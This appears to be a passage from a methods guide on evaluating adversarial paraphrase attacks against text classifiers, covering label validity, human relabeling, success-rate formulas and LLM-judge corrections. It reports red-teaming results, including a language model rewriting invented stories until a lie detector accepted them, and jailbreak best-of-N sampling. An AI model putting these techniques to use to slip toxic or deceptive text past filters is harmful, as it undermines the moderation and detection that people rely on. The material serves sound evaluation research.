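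Detoxification aims to change the label by rewriting a toxic text to say the same thing politely. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite hate speech, and checked content and toxicity separately because a good rewrite has to keep the content and remove the toxicity. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) also required rewrites to preserve the original emotion. An angry post then stays negative but is no longer toxic, so the rewrite could be valid for testing a sentiment classifier but not a toxicity classifier.

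### What the label depends on

Who or what can confirm a label after a rewrite depends on the kind of label.

| The label depends on | Examples | What can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| What the text says | Sentiment of a review, truth of a claim | Readers, who also need the evidence if the text is a factual claim |
| How the text says it | Toxicity, formality | Several raters who follow the dataset's definition |
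| Where the text came from | A lie, a machine-written text | A record of how the text came about |

An attack can easily change the correct label of a factual claim, because that label depends on the claim's content. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) searched for single words that mislead a fact-checking classifier when placed before a claim. The classifier labels whether a piece of evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. One such word, "none", often changed the output from "supported" to "refuted", but it can also reverse the claim's meaning, which makes "refuted" the correct label.

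Eight of the 18 strongest words were negations. On supported claims, the ten most effective words cut the classifier's F-score from 0.94 to an average of 0.06. When the researchers made the search also preserve the claim's meaning, only one of the 18 strongest words was a negation, and the F-score fell only to 0.70. Much of the original drop probably came from claims whose correct label had changed.

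A fact-checking label depends on both the claim and the evidence, so a rater has to see both. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, set out rules for a contest in which the organizers would check submitted claims by hand. They multiplied each attacker's score by the share of claims that passed. If an attack's accepted claims fooled the systems 60% of the time, but only half of its claims were acceptable, it scored 30%. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists a similar measure, the correctness rate, which is the share of claims that are well formed and have the correct label and evidence.

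Toxicity and formality depend on how readers react. For example, "Get lost, you moron" and "Please leave" make the same request, but only the first is an insult. The tester can't determine from a document whether a paraphrase is still toxic or formal, so several people need to judge it.

Raters are little help in checking a label that depends on a text's origin. A made-up story remains made up after a rewrite, but Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) report in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* that people who judge directly whether a story is a lie do no better than chance. Software cannot settle a text's origin either. *MixDetect* (2026), a system that estimates how much of a text an AI has edited, comes with a warning that its estimates do not establish authorship with certainty. The tester therefore has to record who or what wrote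 each original and what rewrote it.

Even a complete record does not settle whether paraphrasing a text gives it a new author. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to identify whether a text was written by humans, treated as one author, or by one of six language models. Its F-score on news articles was 0.72. After ChatGPT paraphrased the articles once, the score was 0.26 if the correct label was the original writer and 0.65 if it was ChatGPT.

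The choice of label also affects tests of AI-text detectors. The researchers trained a BERT detector and tested it on texts that ChatGPT had paraphrased, including human-written ones. On news articles, the detector scored 0.83 when paraphrased human texts still counted as human and 0.60 when they counted as AI-written. On answers from an internet forum, the order was reversed, with scores of 0.51 and 0.88.

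Tripto and colleagues suggest keeping the original author as the label where content matters most, as in plagiarism cases, and changing the label to the paraphraser where style matters most, as in AI-text detection. *D2C-Routing* (2026) instead labels the origin of the content and the origin of the wording separately, which gives four combinations of human and AI. A tester can avoid choosing between the first two conventions by having a machine paraphrase only machine-written texts, because the paraphrases count as AI-written under both.

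### How paraphrasing softens offensive texts

Softening is toning down a text so far that its correct label may change. Language models do this even when nobody asks them to, as Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Taboo for You?*

Researchers collected 599 slurs and other sensitive expressions from specialized dictionaries, then took 23,347 sentences from a large collection of web pages, with up to 45 containing each expression. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each sentence three times, with no instruction except to paraphrase it. Only 232 of the 70,041 outputs, or 0.3%, were direct refusals.

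Ten native English speakers who had taught or done research in linguistics then classified a sample of originals and paraphrases. The researchers sampled 2,500 sentences and obtained annotations for 2,269. The experts did not know which sentences were originals. They used four levels:

1. Formal or polite
2. Informal, such as harmless slang
3. Derogatory, such as an insult aimed at a person or group
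4. Taboo, meaning obscene or highly offensive

For each level c, the average shift is

Δ_c = average of (level of the paraphrase − c),

taken over all pairs whose original is at level c. A taboo sentence with an informal paraphrase contributes 2 − 4 = −2.

| Level of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
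| Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.7 | 15.6% |

In one published example, the original text contains a homophobic slur addressed to someone, followed by a question about the risk of getting HIV from oral sex. All three paraphrases keep the question, so a check of meaning could easily accept them, but two replace the slur with "individual" and the third omits it.

Rater error may explain part of the shift. A sentence at the top of the scale can only move down, so any mistake about a taboo sentence or its paraphrase looks like softening. But if mistakes were the only cause, about as many pairs would move up as down. The researchers rejected this symmetry using Bowker's test (p < 0.0001).

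These results show that a changed prediction is not always a classifier error. Paraphrasing made 58.9% of the derogatory sentences informal or polite. Suppose a toxicity filter agreed perfectly with the experts and flagged only derogatory and taboo texts. It would correctly let through about 59% of the paraphrases of derogatory sentences, but a script that counted changed labels would report this as a 59% attack success rate. Removing refusals would hardly affect this figure.

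The exact rates apply to one small model from 2024 and to sentences chosen for their offensive vocabulary. The experts also saw both versions of a sentence in the same batch of 500, so they may sometimes have recognized a pair.

Softening a text does not always change its label. A negative review can become milder and still be negative, so the paraphrase can be valid for a sentiment test if the tester accepts the change in meaning. Softening is more likely to change a label that depends on a severity cutoff, such as toxicity. A mild insult needs only a little softening to stop being toxic, while a violent threat may remain toxic even in polite language.

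### Why a language model should not relabel the texts alone

Labeling the variants with a language model would save the cost of human raters, but the model may not detect the softening. Ferrara and colleagues had six small open models sort the same sentences into the four levels, and the models matched the experts' labels only 35% to 52% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 14B's labels, the average fall for taboo sentences was only 0.60, compared with 1.7 in the experts' labels. A tester who relied on Qwen's labels would probably accept many softened paraphrases as still offensive.

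Newer models can make the opposite mistake. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with the crowd raters of Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly labeled 12% of non-toxic comments as toxic when they contained no "you" or similar word, and 51% when they contained four or more such words. A single crowd rater's error rates were 6% and 10%. The model labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias.

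A faithful paraphrase can easily turn "you should check your facts" into "people should check their facts". The classifier may then change its label from toxic to harmless, even though people would give both versions the same label.

High overall agreement with people does not rule out this kind of error. Yue and Vance prove that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 could still produce labels in which toxicity rises in deeper replies, when human labels show a slight fall. This can happen when the labeler's errors correlate with the feature under study. In a paraphrase test, the most harmful errors are those that correlate with whatever the generator tends to change, such as pronouns, swear words or formality. A language model can sort the variants so that people check the doubtful ones first, but people should decide the label.

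### What AdvGLUE's filters removed

AdvGLUE, the benchmark that supplied PromptAttack's similarity thresholds, shows how few automatic attacks survive a strict process. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks. Six of the methods skipped the filters because they used examples that people had written or designed, or added distracting text such as a random web address. The output of the other eight went through three filters:

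1. The transfer filter kept an example only if it fooled all three of the models that the researchers attacked, which were a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models.
2. The fidelity filter removed word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrote whole sentences, it kept the examples with the highest BERTScore.
3. Five crowd workers labeled each remaining example. It survived if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one.

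To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 practice texts correctly. About 100 people tried for each task, and between 33 and 70 qualified.

The table shows results for five word-level attacks on film review sentences. The first four columns give percentages of all successful attacks. The last column shows how often the workers rejected the examples that reached them.

| Attack | Failed to transfer | Changed too many words | Workers rejected | Total rejected | Rejected among those the workers saw |
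|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO (HowNet substitutes) | 58.9% | 14.7% | 17.2% | 90.7% | 65% |
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 90.6% | 63% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 89.8% | 52% |
| CompAttack (a white-box combination) | 53.6% | 19.9% | 13.1% | 86.6% | 50% |
| TextBugger (typos) | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.8% | 90.0% | 22% |

On the same sentences, the filters rejected 89.3% of the examples from T3 and 89.5% of those from SCPN, two attacks that change sentence structure. They rejected 60% from AdvFever, which rewrites sentences with fixed templates, but that figure comes from very few texts because AdvFever fooled the models less than 1% of the time. Rejection rates were mostly higher on the other tasks, reaching 97.6% for TextFooler on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

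For the five attacks in the table, the two automatic filters removed an average of 78% of the examples, and the workers removed another 12%. Wang and colleagues describe this roughly 90% as examples that change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Their breakdown does not support this, because the filters may also have removed valid examples, such as ones that fool BERT but not RoBERTa. The workers rejected about half of the examples they saw, which is better evidence of how often these attacks invalidate the label.

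TextFooler fooled the models on 95.4% of the film review sentences before filtering and 9.0% after. The workers accepted 37% of the successful variants they saw. If they would have accepted the same share of all its successful variants, the rate of valid successes would be about 35%.

That estimate could be too high or too low. When an attack reverses a sentence's meaning, good classifiers all change their answers, so the transfer filter tends to keep texts whose correct label has changed. The texts it removed may therefore have been valid more often than those that reached the workers. But texts with many changed words were probably valid less often.

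The transfer filter also limits the benchmark to weaknesses that several models share, removing those specific to one model. That is reasonable for a fixed test set for many models, but someone testing one classifier should leave the filter out, because an attacker needs to fool only that classifier.

Choosing test texts that a model gets wrong can also distort comparisons between classifiers. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models to remove easy texts from four test sets. The remaining texts were especially hard for classifiers built on the model used for filtering. The ranking of the classifiers also changed depending on which model was used. On one task, most classifiers scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

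Wang and colleagues respond to this concern by pointing to ELECTRA, which they did not use to select examples. It averaged 41.7% on AdvGLUE, compared with 50.2% for a RoBERTa model. This suggests that the selected weaknesses are not specific to BERT and RoBERTa, but it does not show that the ranking would stay the same if the examples had been selected using other models.

### A procedure for relabeling

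*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* offers a good model for checking labels. Participants saw one review at a time and labeled it positive or negative. Each participant saw five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones, and nobody saw both versions of the same review in this part of the study.

Participants correctly labeled 88.8% of the unaltered reviews, which served as a control, and 71.9% of the adversarial ones. The main result, that people put 28.1% of the adversarial reviews in a different class, therefore includes ordinary mistakes they would have made without any attack.

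A tester can estimate how many labels the attack really changed. Let a be the raters' accuracy on the originals, v the share of variants to which they give the original label, and s the share whose correct label has reversed. If there are two labels, and raters are equally accurate on all texts,

v = (1 − s)a + s(1 − a), so s = (a − v) / (2a − 1).

Here s is 0.169/0.776, or about 22%. But the attack may have made some reviews unclear instead of reversing them. If raters guess on unclear texts, the same results would mean about 44% of the variants had become unclear. One rater label per text isn't enough to distinguish these cases. With five labels per text, a reversed text usually gets a clear majority for the other label, while an unclear one tends to split the raters.

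Participants gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's variants, 71.1% of BERT-Attack's and only 55.4% of BAE's, which is little better than guessing. TextFooler's result looks much better than in AdvGLUE, where workers rejected 63% of its variants. But AdvGLUE required four of five workers to agree, and its transfer filter probably favored variants with a changed label.

These studies suggest the following procedure for labels that depend on content or wording:

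1. Give raters the definitions from the dataset that supplied the originals, and the same context. The Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone, for example, so a rater of its variants should not see the surrounding thread.
2. Train the raters on unaltered texts with known labels, and exclude those who get too many wrong.
3. Mix the variants with unaltered originals and show one text at a time. Never show the same rater two versions of a text or reveal the classifier's answer.
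4. Collect five labels for each variant and for its original. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer.
5. Accept a variant if at least four raters choose the original's label. Otherwise, record whether they agreed on another label or disagreed with one another.
6. Apply the same rule to the originals, and set aside any pair whose original fails.

Raters should give priority to the variants that changed the classifier's answer, but their set should include some that did not, so that they do not come to expect the correct label to have changed.

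Requiring more raters to agree on a label excludes more unclear texts, but also more clear ones. The figures in this table are for five hypothetical independent raters, who each label a clear text correctly 88.8% of the time and guess between two labels on an unclear one.

| Votes required for the original label | Label clearly kept: accepted | Unclear: accepted | Label clearly reversed: accepted |
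|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 99% | 50% | 1.2% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 90% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 3% | Almost none |

Even with the four-vote rule, raters would reject one in ten variants that had clearly kept their label. The tester can estimate the actual rate of such rejections by having the originals rated too. If raters reject 12% of the originals and 40% of the variants, the attack accounts for only part of the 40%.

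Asking raters to compare the two versions does not replace this procedure. In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked three raters to score how acceptable an altered Tibetan text was, based on its similarity to the original in appearance and meaning. They kept the altered text only if all three raters gave it a 4 or 5 out of 5. Like the BODEGA score, this rule penalizes a paraphrase for its new wording, and the raters do not label the text.

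### Ambiguous texts

A strict agreement rule can hide real weaknesses in a classifier. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter may write a sarcastic or indirect version that only three in five readers find offensive. The four-vote rule discards this version even though most readers found it offensive. Phang and colleagues note that people often genuinely disagree about difficult texts, so low agreement does not necessarily mean that the labels are wrong.

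The rule for keeping a variant may also be stricter than the one behind the original labels. In Yue and Vance's study, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic. An original with three toxic votes out of five would count as toxic, and a classifier that labeled it non-toxic would be wrong. Discarding a variant with the same three votes leaves the same error uncounted, which makes the classifier look more robust.

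The argument for a strict rule is that a changed prediction is an error only if the text has a correct label. When readers are divided, the classifier's new prediction may match the minority's label. This matters more when a filter based on a model's mistakes has selected the texts, because such filters tend to select ambiguous ones. Phang and colleagues found that their filtered test sets contained too many texts with low agreement, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels.

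A tester can keep the disputed variants but report them separately from clear successes. Suppose 100 variants change a classifier's answer. If 40 of them get at least four votes for the original label and 15 get exactly three, the tester can report 40 clear successes and 15 disputed variants.

The votes on the originals help explain the disputed cases. If all five raters called the original toxic but only three called the variant toxic, the generator probably softened the text. If the original also got only three votes, it was already ambiguous, and almost any rewording might have changed the classifier's prediction.

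## Computing and reporting robustness

After checking each variant's meaning and label, the tester knows which variants are valid and how many of those fooled the classifier. The tester must then choose what to divide this count by to get a success rate, and different choices give very different rates.

### One attack, three success rates

In this invented example, a tester has 1,000 toxic texts, and the victim classifier catches 900 of them. The tester asks a generator for one rewrite of each of the 900 and submits every reply to the classifier.

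| Reply | Number | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 90 |
| Corrupted output | 36 | 24 |
| Rewrite with a changed meaning or label | 116 | 80 |
| Valid variant | 658 | 132 |
| Total | 900 | 326 |

A script that only compares labels would report a success rate of 326/900, or 36.2%. But only 132 of the 326 replies are adversarial examples.

Morris and colleagues define the two standard measures in words, and they are easy to write as formulas. Let N be the number of texts, C the number that the classifier gets right before the attack, and S the number of those for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Then

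attack success rate = S / C = 132/900 = 14.7%

after-attack accuracy = (C − S) / N = (900 − 132)/1,000 = 76.8%.

The two are linked. After-attack accuracy is the original accuracy, C/N, multiplied by 1 minus the success rate.

A third measure leaves out the originals for which the generator produced no valid variant. If V is the number of originals with a valid variant, the success rate among them is S/V = 132/658, or 20.1%.

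| What the tester counts | Success rate | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every changed label, out of 900 attacked originals | 36.2% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial examples, out of 900 attacked originals | 14.7% | 76.8% |
| Adversarial examples, out of 658 valid variants | 20.1% | 71.9% |

The accuracy in the last row is an estimate based on the assumption that valid variants of the other 242 originals would have fooled the classifier equally often.

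The 14.7% is an attacker's success rate with this generator and one attempt per text. It would fall if the generator refused more often, even though the classifier would be no safer. The 20.1% is a better measure of the classifier itself, because it is the rate at which faithful paraphrases get past it. A report should give both rates and the counts used to compute them.

Wang and colleagues also calculate a filter rate, the share of apparent successes that the checks remove. Here it is 1 − 132/326, or about 60%. When the filter rate is high, even small errors in the checks could change the result considerably.

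After-attack accuracy also depends on which texts the test set contains. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 harmless texts without attacking them, and the classifier labels 950 of them correctly. The attack then lowers overall accuracy only from 92.5% to 85.9%, although it succeeds on the toxic texts just as often as before.

### Sampling error and missing variants

With only 658 valid variants, chance affects the 20.1%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a rate p measured on n texts, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

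[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 132/658 and n = 658, the interval runs from 17.2% to 23.3%. The interval also gives sensible results for small tests. If an attack fails on all 50 texts in a test, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%, so this result does not show that the classifier is immune.

Here n should be the number of originals, not the number of variants. Ten rewrites of one post tend to succeed or fail together, so counting them as ten separate results would make the interval too narrow.

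The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the 242 originals without a valid variant. These may differ from the rest because generators refuse some kinds of text more often. The tester can bound their effect. If none of them could have produced an adversarial example, the success rate would be 132/900, or 14.7%, and after-attack accuracy would be 76.8%. If all of them could have, the success rate would be (132 + 242)/900, or 41.6%, and after-attack accuracy would be 52.6%.

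These bounds are wide because they allow for very unlikely cases. A narrower range requires an assumption, such as that valid variants of the missing originals would succeed between half as often and twice as often as those of the other originals. The overall rate would then lie between about 17% and 25%. The tester can reduce the uncertainty more reliably by using a different generator to produce valid variants for some of the missing originals.

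### Several attempts per text

Most attacks try several rewrites of each original and keep the best one, so the results depend on whether invalid rewrites are filtered out before or after that choice. Suppose the classifier gives three rewrites of one toxic post toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.45, all below its threshold of 0.5. The first is a refusal, the second is too soft to count as toxic, and the third is valid. A search that keeps the lowest-scoring rewrite returns the refusal. If the tester filters only that final result, the post counts as a failed attack, even though the search had found an adversarial example.

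Filtering too late therefore makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and not filtering at all makes it look less robust. The next table extends the 1,000-text example to several rewrites per original, assuming that each rewrite has a 36.2% chance of changing the label and a 14.7% chance of being an adversarial example, independently of the others. The search stops at the first rewrite that changes the label or, in the last column, at the first that changes the label and passes the checks.

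| Rewrites per original | No filter | Filter after the search | Filter during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 33.8% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 40.0% | 79.5% |

Only the last column measures how often the attack could find an adversarial example. Morris and colleagues likewise apply their constraints at every step of the search.

The last column follows the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with k as the number of attempts. Real attacks usually gain less from extra attempts, partly because some texts are much easier to disguise than others. If pᵢ is the chance of success for text i, the expected success rate after k attempts is

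1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ,

which is never higher than the formula gives for the average p. The easy texts succeed early, and later attempts go to the hard ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). The success rate after k attempts is then

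1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α = 1, this simplifies to k/(β + k). With β = 6, one attempt succeeds on 1/7 of the texts, or 14.3%, and ten attempts succeed on 10/16, or 62.5%. If every text had the same 14.3% chance, ten attempts would succeed on 78.6%.

Feng and colleagues tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. A tester could use the same approach to estimate what an attacker with a larger query budget might achieve.

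The model still requires repeated attempts on the same text to be independent, and paraphrases often aren't. A generator may write nearly the same sentence several times, which makes extra attempts less useful. If the generator is given the classifier's earlier outputs, later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. It is therefore best to measure the success rate directly after 1, 2, 5 and 10 attempts and use a formula only for larger numbers of attempts.

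The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, an attack that makes random small changes to a prompt was less successful than a trained attack on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts can be badly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The new jailbreak's result was selected from 392 responses per request, while the established one's came from a single response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

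They also measured how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open chatbot from 2023, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%.

More randomness in the generator raised the best-of-49 success rate even when the average success rate of a single response barely changed. It gave more requests at least a small chance of success, and a small chance on each attempt becomes a large chance over many attempts. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts and the generator's temperature, which controls its randomness.

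### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If an LLM judge decides which variants are valid, some of the apparent successes will be invalid. The simplest correction uses the judge's precision, the share of accepted variants that people confirm as valid:

corrected success rate = apparent success rate × precision.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* applies this correction to jailbreaks. If the judge's precision is 0.67, as it was for the one Zinkovich and colleagues chose, an apparent success rate of 30% becomes about 20%. Precision has to be measured on variants that changed the classifier's label, because only those count as successes.

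This correction leaves out valid variants that the judge rejected. Suppose a judge reviews the 326 replies that the classifier passed as harmless in the 1,000-text example. It accepts 120 of the 132 valid variants and 40 of the 194 other replies. The apparent success rate is 160/900, or 17.8%. The judge's precision is 120/160, or 75%, so the corrected rate is 13.3%. To get the true rate of 14.7%, the tester also has to divide by the judge's recall, which is 120/132, or about 91%.

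Precision also depends on the attack. If only 10% of the 326 replies were valid, the same judge would accept about 30 valid variants and 60 invalid ones. Its precision would be about 33%, even though the judge would be no worse at recognizing either kind. A precision measured on one attack can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that allows for such shifts. Let r be the share of reviewed variants that the judge accepts, q₁ the share of valid variants that it accepts, and q₀ the share of invalid variants that it rejects. Then

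share that is really valid = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, r = 160/326 = 0.491, q₁ = 120/132 = 0.909 and q₀ = 154/194 = 0.794. The formula gives 0.285/0.703, or about 40.5%, which matches the correct count of 132 out of 326.

In practice, the tester has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from variants that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this. If people had labeled 100 valid and 100 invalid variants, the interval for the valid share would run from about 29% to 51%. That corresponds to a success rate of roughly 11% to 18% of the 900 originals, so the estimate is considerably uncertain even with a fairly good judge.

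The denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the judge separates valid from invalid variants. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As it approaches 0, small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the denominator before trusting any correction.

The judge also has to be checked on each system under comparison. In Fiedler's tests with biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When the correction used the same estimates for both models, it could favor the wrong one with high confidence.

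A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on the outputs of each system, and attacks actually succeed half the time on both. The apparent success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system. Testers comparing classifiers or generators should have people label a separate sample for each.

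Human reviewers can also focus on the originals where the attack seems to have succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several rewrites that the judge accepts for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each accepted rewrite has a 50% chance of being valid, three independent ones will include at least one valid rewrite 87.5% of the time. The chance is lower if the judge makes the same mistake on similar rewrites, so it is safest for a person to read all three.

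### Humans and a language model against a lie detector

An experiment from 2026 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* compares attacks by people and by Llama 3.3, an open language model, on a classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive.

The stories came from Hippocorpus, a collection in which some people describe events they remember and others invent stories from short summaries of those events. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, on 4,542 of them, and it labeled 78% of the 505 test stories correctly. For the attacks, they used 262 test stories that the model had labeled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

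People and Llama received the same instructions. They had to make a lie look truthful or a truth look deceptive while keeping the meaning, writing natural and grammatical text, and staying within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, they were given the classifier's label and confidence for the new version and all earlier ones. An attack ended when the label changed or after ten attempts.

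The researchers collected 330 attacks from each side and then removed some:

- They excluded 52 of Llama's attacks because at least one rewrite was more than 20 words too short, which left 278. The website had enforced the length limit for the human participants.
- They excluded 37 people who had failed attention checks, which left 293.
- To check meaning, 349 other people rated how realistically each final rewrite followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. On a scale from 1 to 5, the originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. The researchers removed the lowest-rated human rewrites until the human group no longer differed clearly from the originals. This excluded 70 rewrites and left 223.

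The check on meaning is fairly weak. A rewrite can fit a three-sentence summary and still change a detail, which can make a true story partly untrue. The researchers also compared group averages, so they kept every Llama rewrite, no matter how low its rating.

The table shows how often the remaining attacks changed the classifier's label.

| Attack | Humans | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truths | 52.7% | 90.6% |
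| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| All stories | 52.5% | 54.0% |

People and Llama had similar combined success rates, but the separate rates for lies and truths show that they were good at different things. Llama's combined rate also depends on the mix of lies and truths. Llama attacked 160 lies and 118 truths, and with equal numbers its combined rate would have been about 47%. For an insurer trying to catch invented claims, the important figure is Llama's 90.6% success rate on lies.

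Success rates also depend on which attacks are excluded. If Llama's 52 excluded attacks count as failures, its overall success rate falls from 54.0% to 45.5%. If the 70 rewrites removed for changing the meaning count as failures, the human success rate falls from 52.5% to 39.9%.

Llama's rewrites tended to have the features that the researchers associate with truthful stories, such as fewer words about thinking, whichever label it was told to target. People moved these features in opposite directions depending on the target label. The result may be partly specific to Llama, which the researchers chose because it was the strongest of three models overall. But Qwen 3 lowered the classifier's confidence in true stories by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for Llama.

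#### How much plain paraphrasing explains

Llama's ordinary style might make any story look truthful, in which case its paraphrases of lies could fool the classifier even without instructions to do so. To test this, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase each story once, without mentioning lies or a classifier, and compared the results with its first attempts in the main experiment.

| First attempt | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies |
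|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Told to fool the classifier | 53.8% | 0.0% |

The instruction to fool the classifier added 18.4 percentage points on lies. Plain paraphrasing alone achieved about two-thirds of the first-attempt success rate. This baseline also accounts for how the originals were selected. The stories started with unusually high confidence scores, so almost any rewording was likely to lower them.

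A high baseline is itself a serious weakness, because people can get a false story past the classifier without meaning to, for example by asking a language model to tidy it up. The classifier may have learned the style of one collection more than general signs of lying, since its accuracy was only 51% to 59% on four other collections of true and deceptive texts.

The plain paraphrase had one attempt and the attack had up to ten, so the experiment does not show how much of the 90.6% came from the classifier's feedback. If ten plain paraphrases each had an independent 35.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time.

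When the victim classifier's answers vary from run to run, the tester also needs a baseline that submits the unchanged original as many times as the attack submits variants. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about texts and images, includes both this baseline and plain paraphrasing. Attacks on its main target model, Jev, changed more answers than reruns did in all 16 groups of texts. After the researchers checked the variants, the attacks also changed more answers than plain paraphrasing did in all 16 groups.

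#### Why accuracy and AUC disagree

After Llama's attacks, the lie detector's accuracy on the attacked stories was 0.46, worse than a coin toss, but its AUC was 0.77, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen truthful story a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy depends on which side of the threshold each score falls on.

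Suppose two true stories have truthfulness scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and two rewritten lies have 0.60 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier calls all four truthful, so its accuracy is 50%. But both true stories score higher than both lies, so the AUC is 1. Llama's attacks similarly pushed most lies over the threshold but left most true stories with high scores. The human attacks moved stories in both directions, which mixed up the order much more. Accuracy after the human attacks was similar, at 0.48, but the AUC was only 0.59.

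The attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so many of the lies ended up just above the threshold. The AUC of 0.77 therefore does not show that a higher threshold would solve the problem, because an attacker would keep paraphrasing to get past it.

A tester should calculate every "before" figure on the same texts as the "after" figure. The researchers compare the AUC after the attacks, 0.77, with the AUC on the full test set, 0.86. But they attacked only stories that the classifier had labeled correctly with high confidence. Before the attacks, every true story in that group scored at least 0.8 and every lie at most 0.2, so the AUC was 1. The attacks therefore lowered the AUC by 0.23, rather than 0.09.

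### Fixed test sets and fresh attacks

A tester who wants to compare several classifiers can give them all the same altered texts or attack each one separately. A fixed test set takes less work, and people need to check the altered texts only once. It also lets the tester detect smaller differences between classifiers, because every classifier is tested on the same texts.

For example, suppose two classifiers label the same 658 valid variants, having both labeled all the originals correctly. One gets 132 wrong and the other 110, and they share 100 of these errors. The first is therefore wrong alone on 32 variants and the second on only 10. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance between equally robust classifiers, but someone comparing their separate confidence intervals could overlook it because the intervals overlap.

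The drawback is that a fixed set reflects the weaknesses of whichever model the attacks targeted. *DecisionRobust* tested five other models on the same altered texts that were written to fool Jev. The table shows the results for 50 film review sentences. The checked rates count only variants that passed the researchers' checks.

| Model | Any changed answer | After checking the variants |
|---|---|---|
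| Jev (the attacks' target) | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% |

Jev seems by far the least robust, but it was the only model the attacks were developed against. Attacks developed against OpenJEV might make OpenJEV look worst. The checks also matter when comparing models. AutoTrust changed its answer more often than KEV overall but less often on valid variants, although with so few sentences the second difference is only about four texts.

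The bias remains when people write the texts. Phang and colleagues studied two test sets written by people trying to fool a particular model. The texts were harder for every model, but there were signs that they were especially hard for the models the writers had targeted. AdvGLUE's transfer filter reduces this problem.

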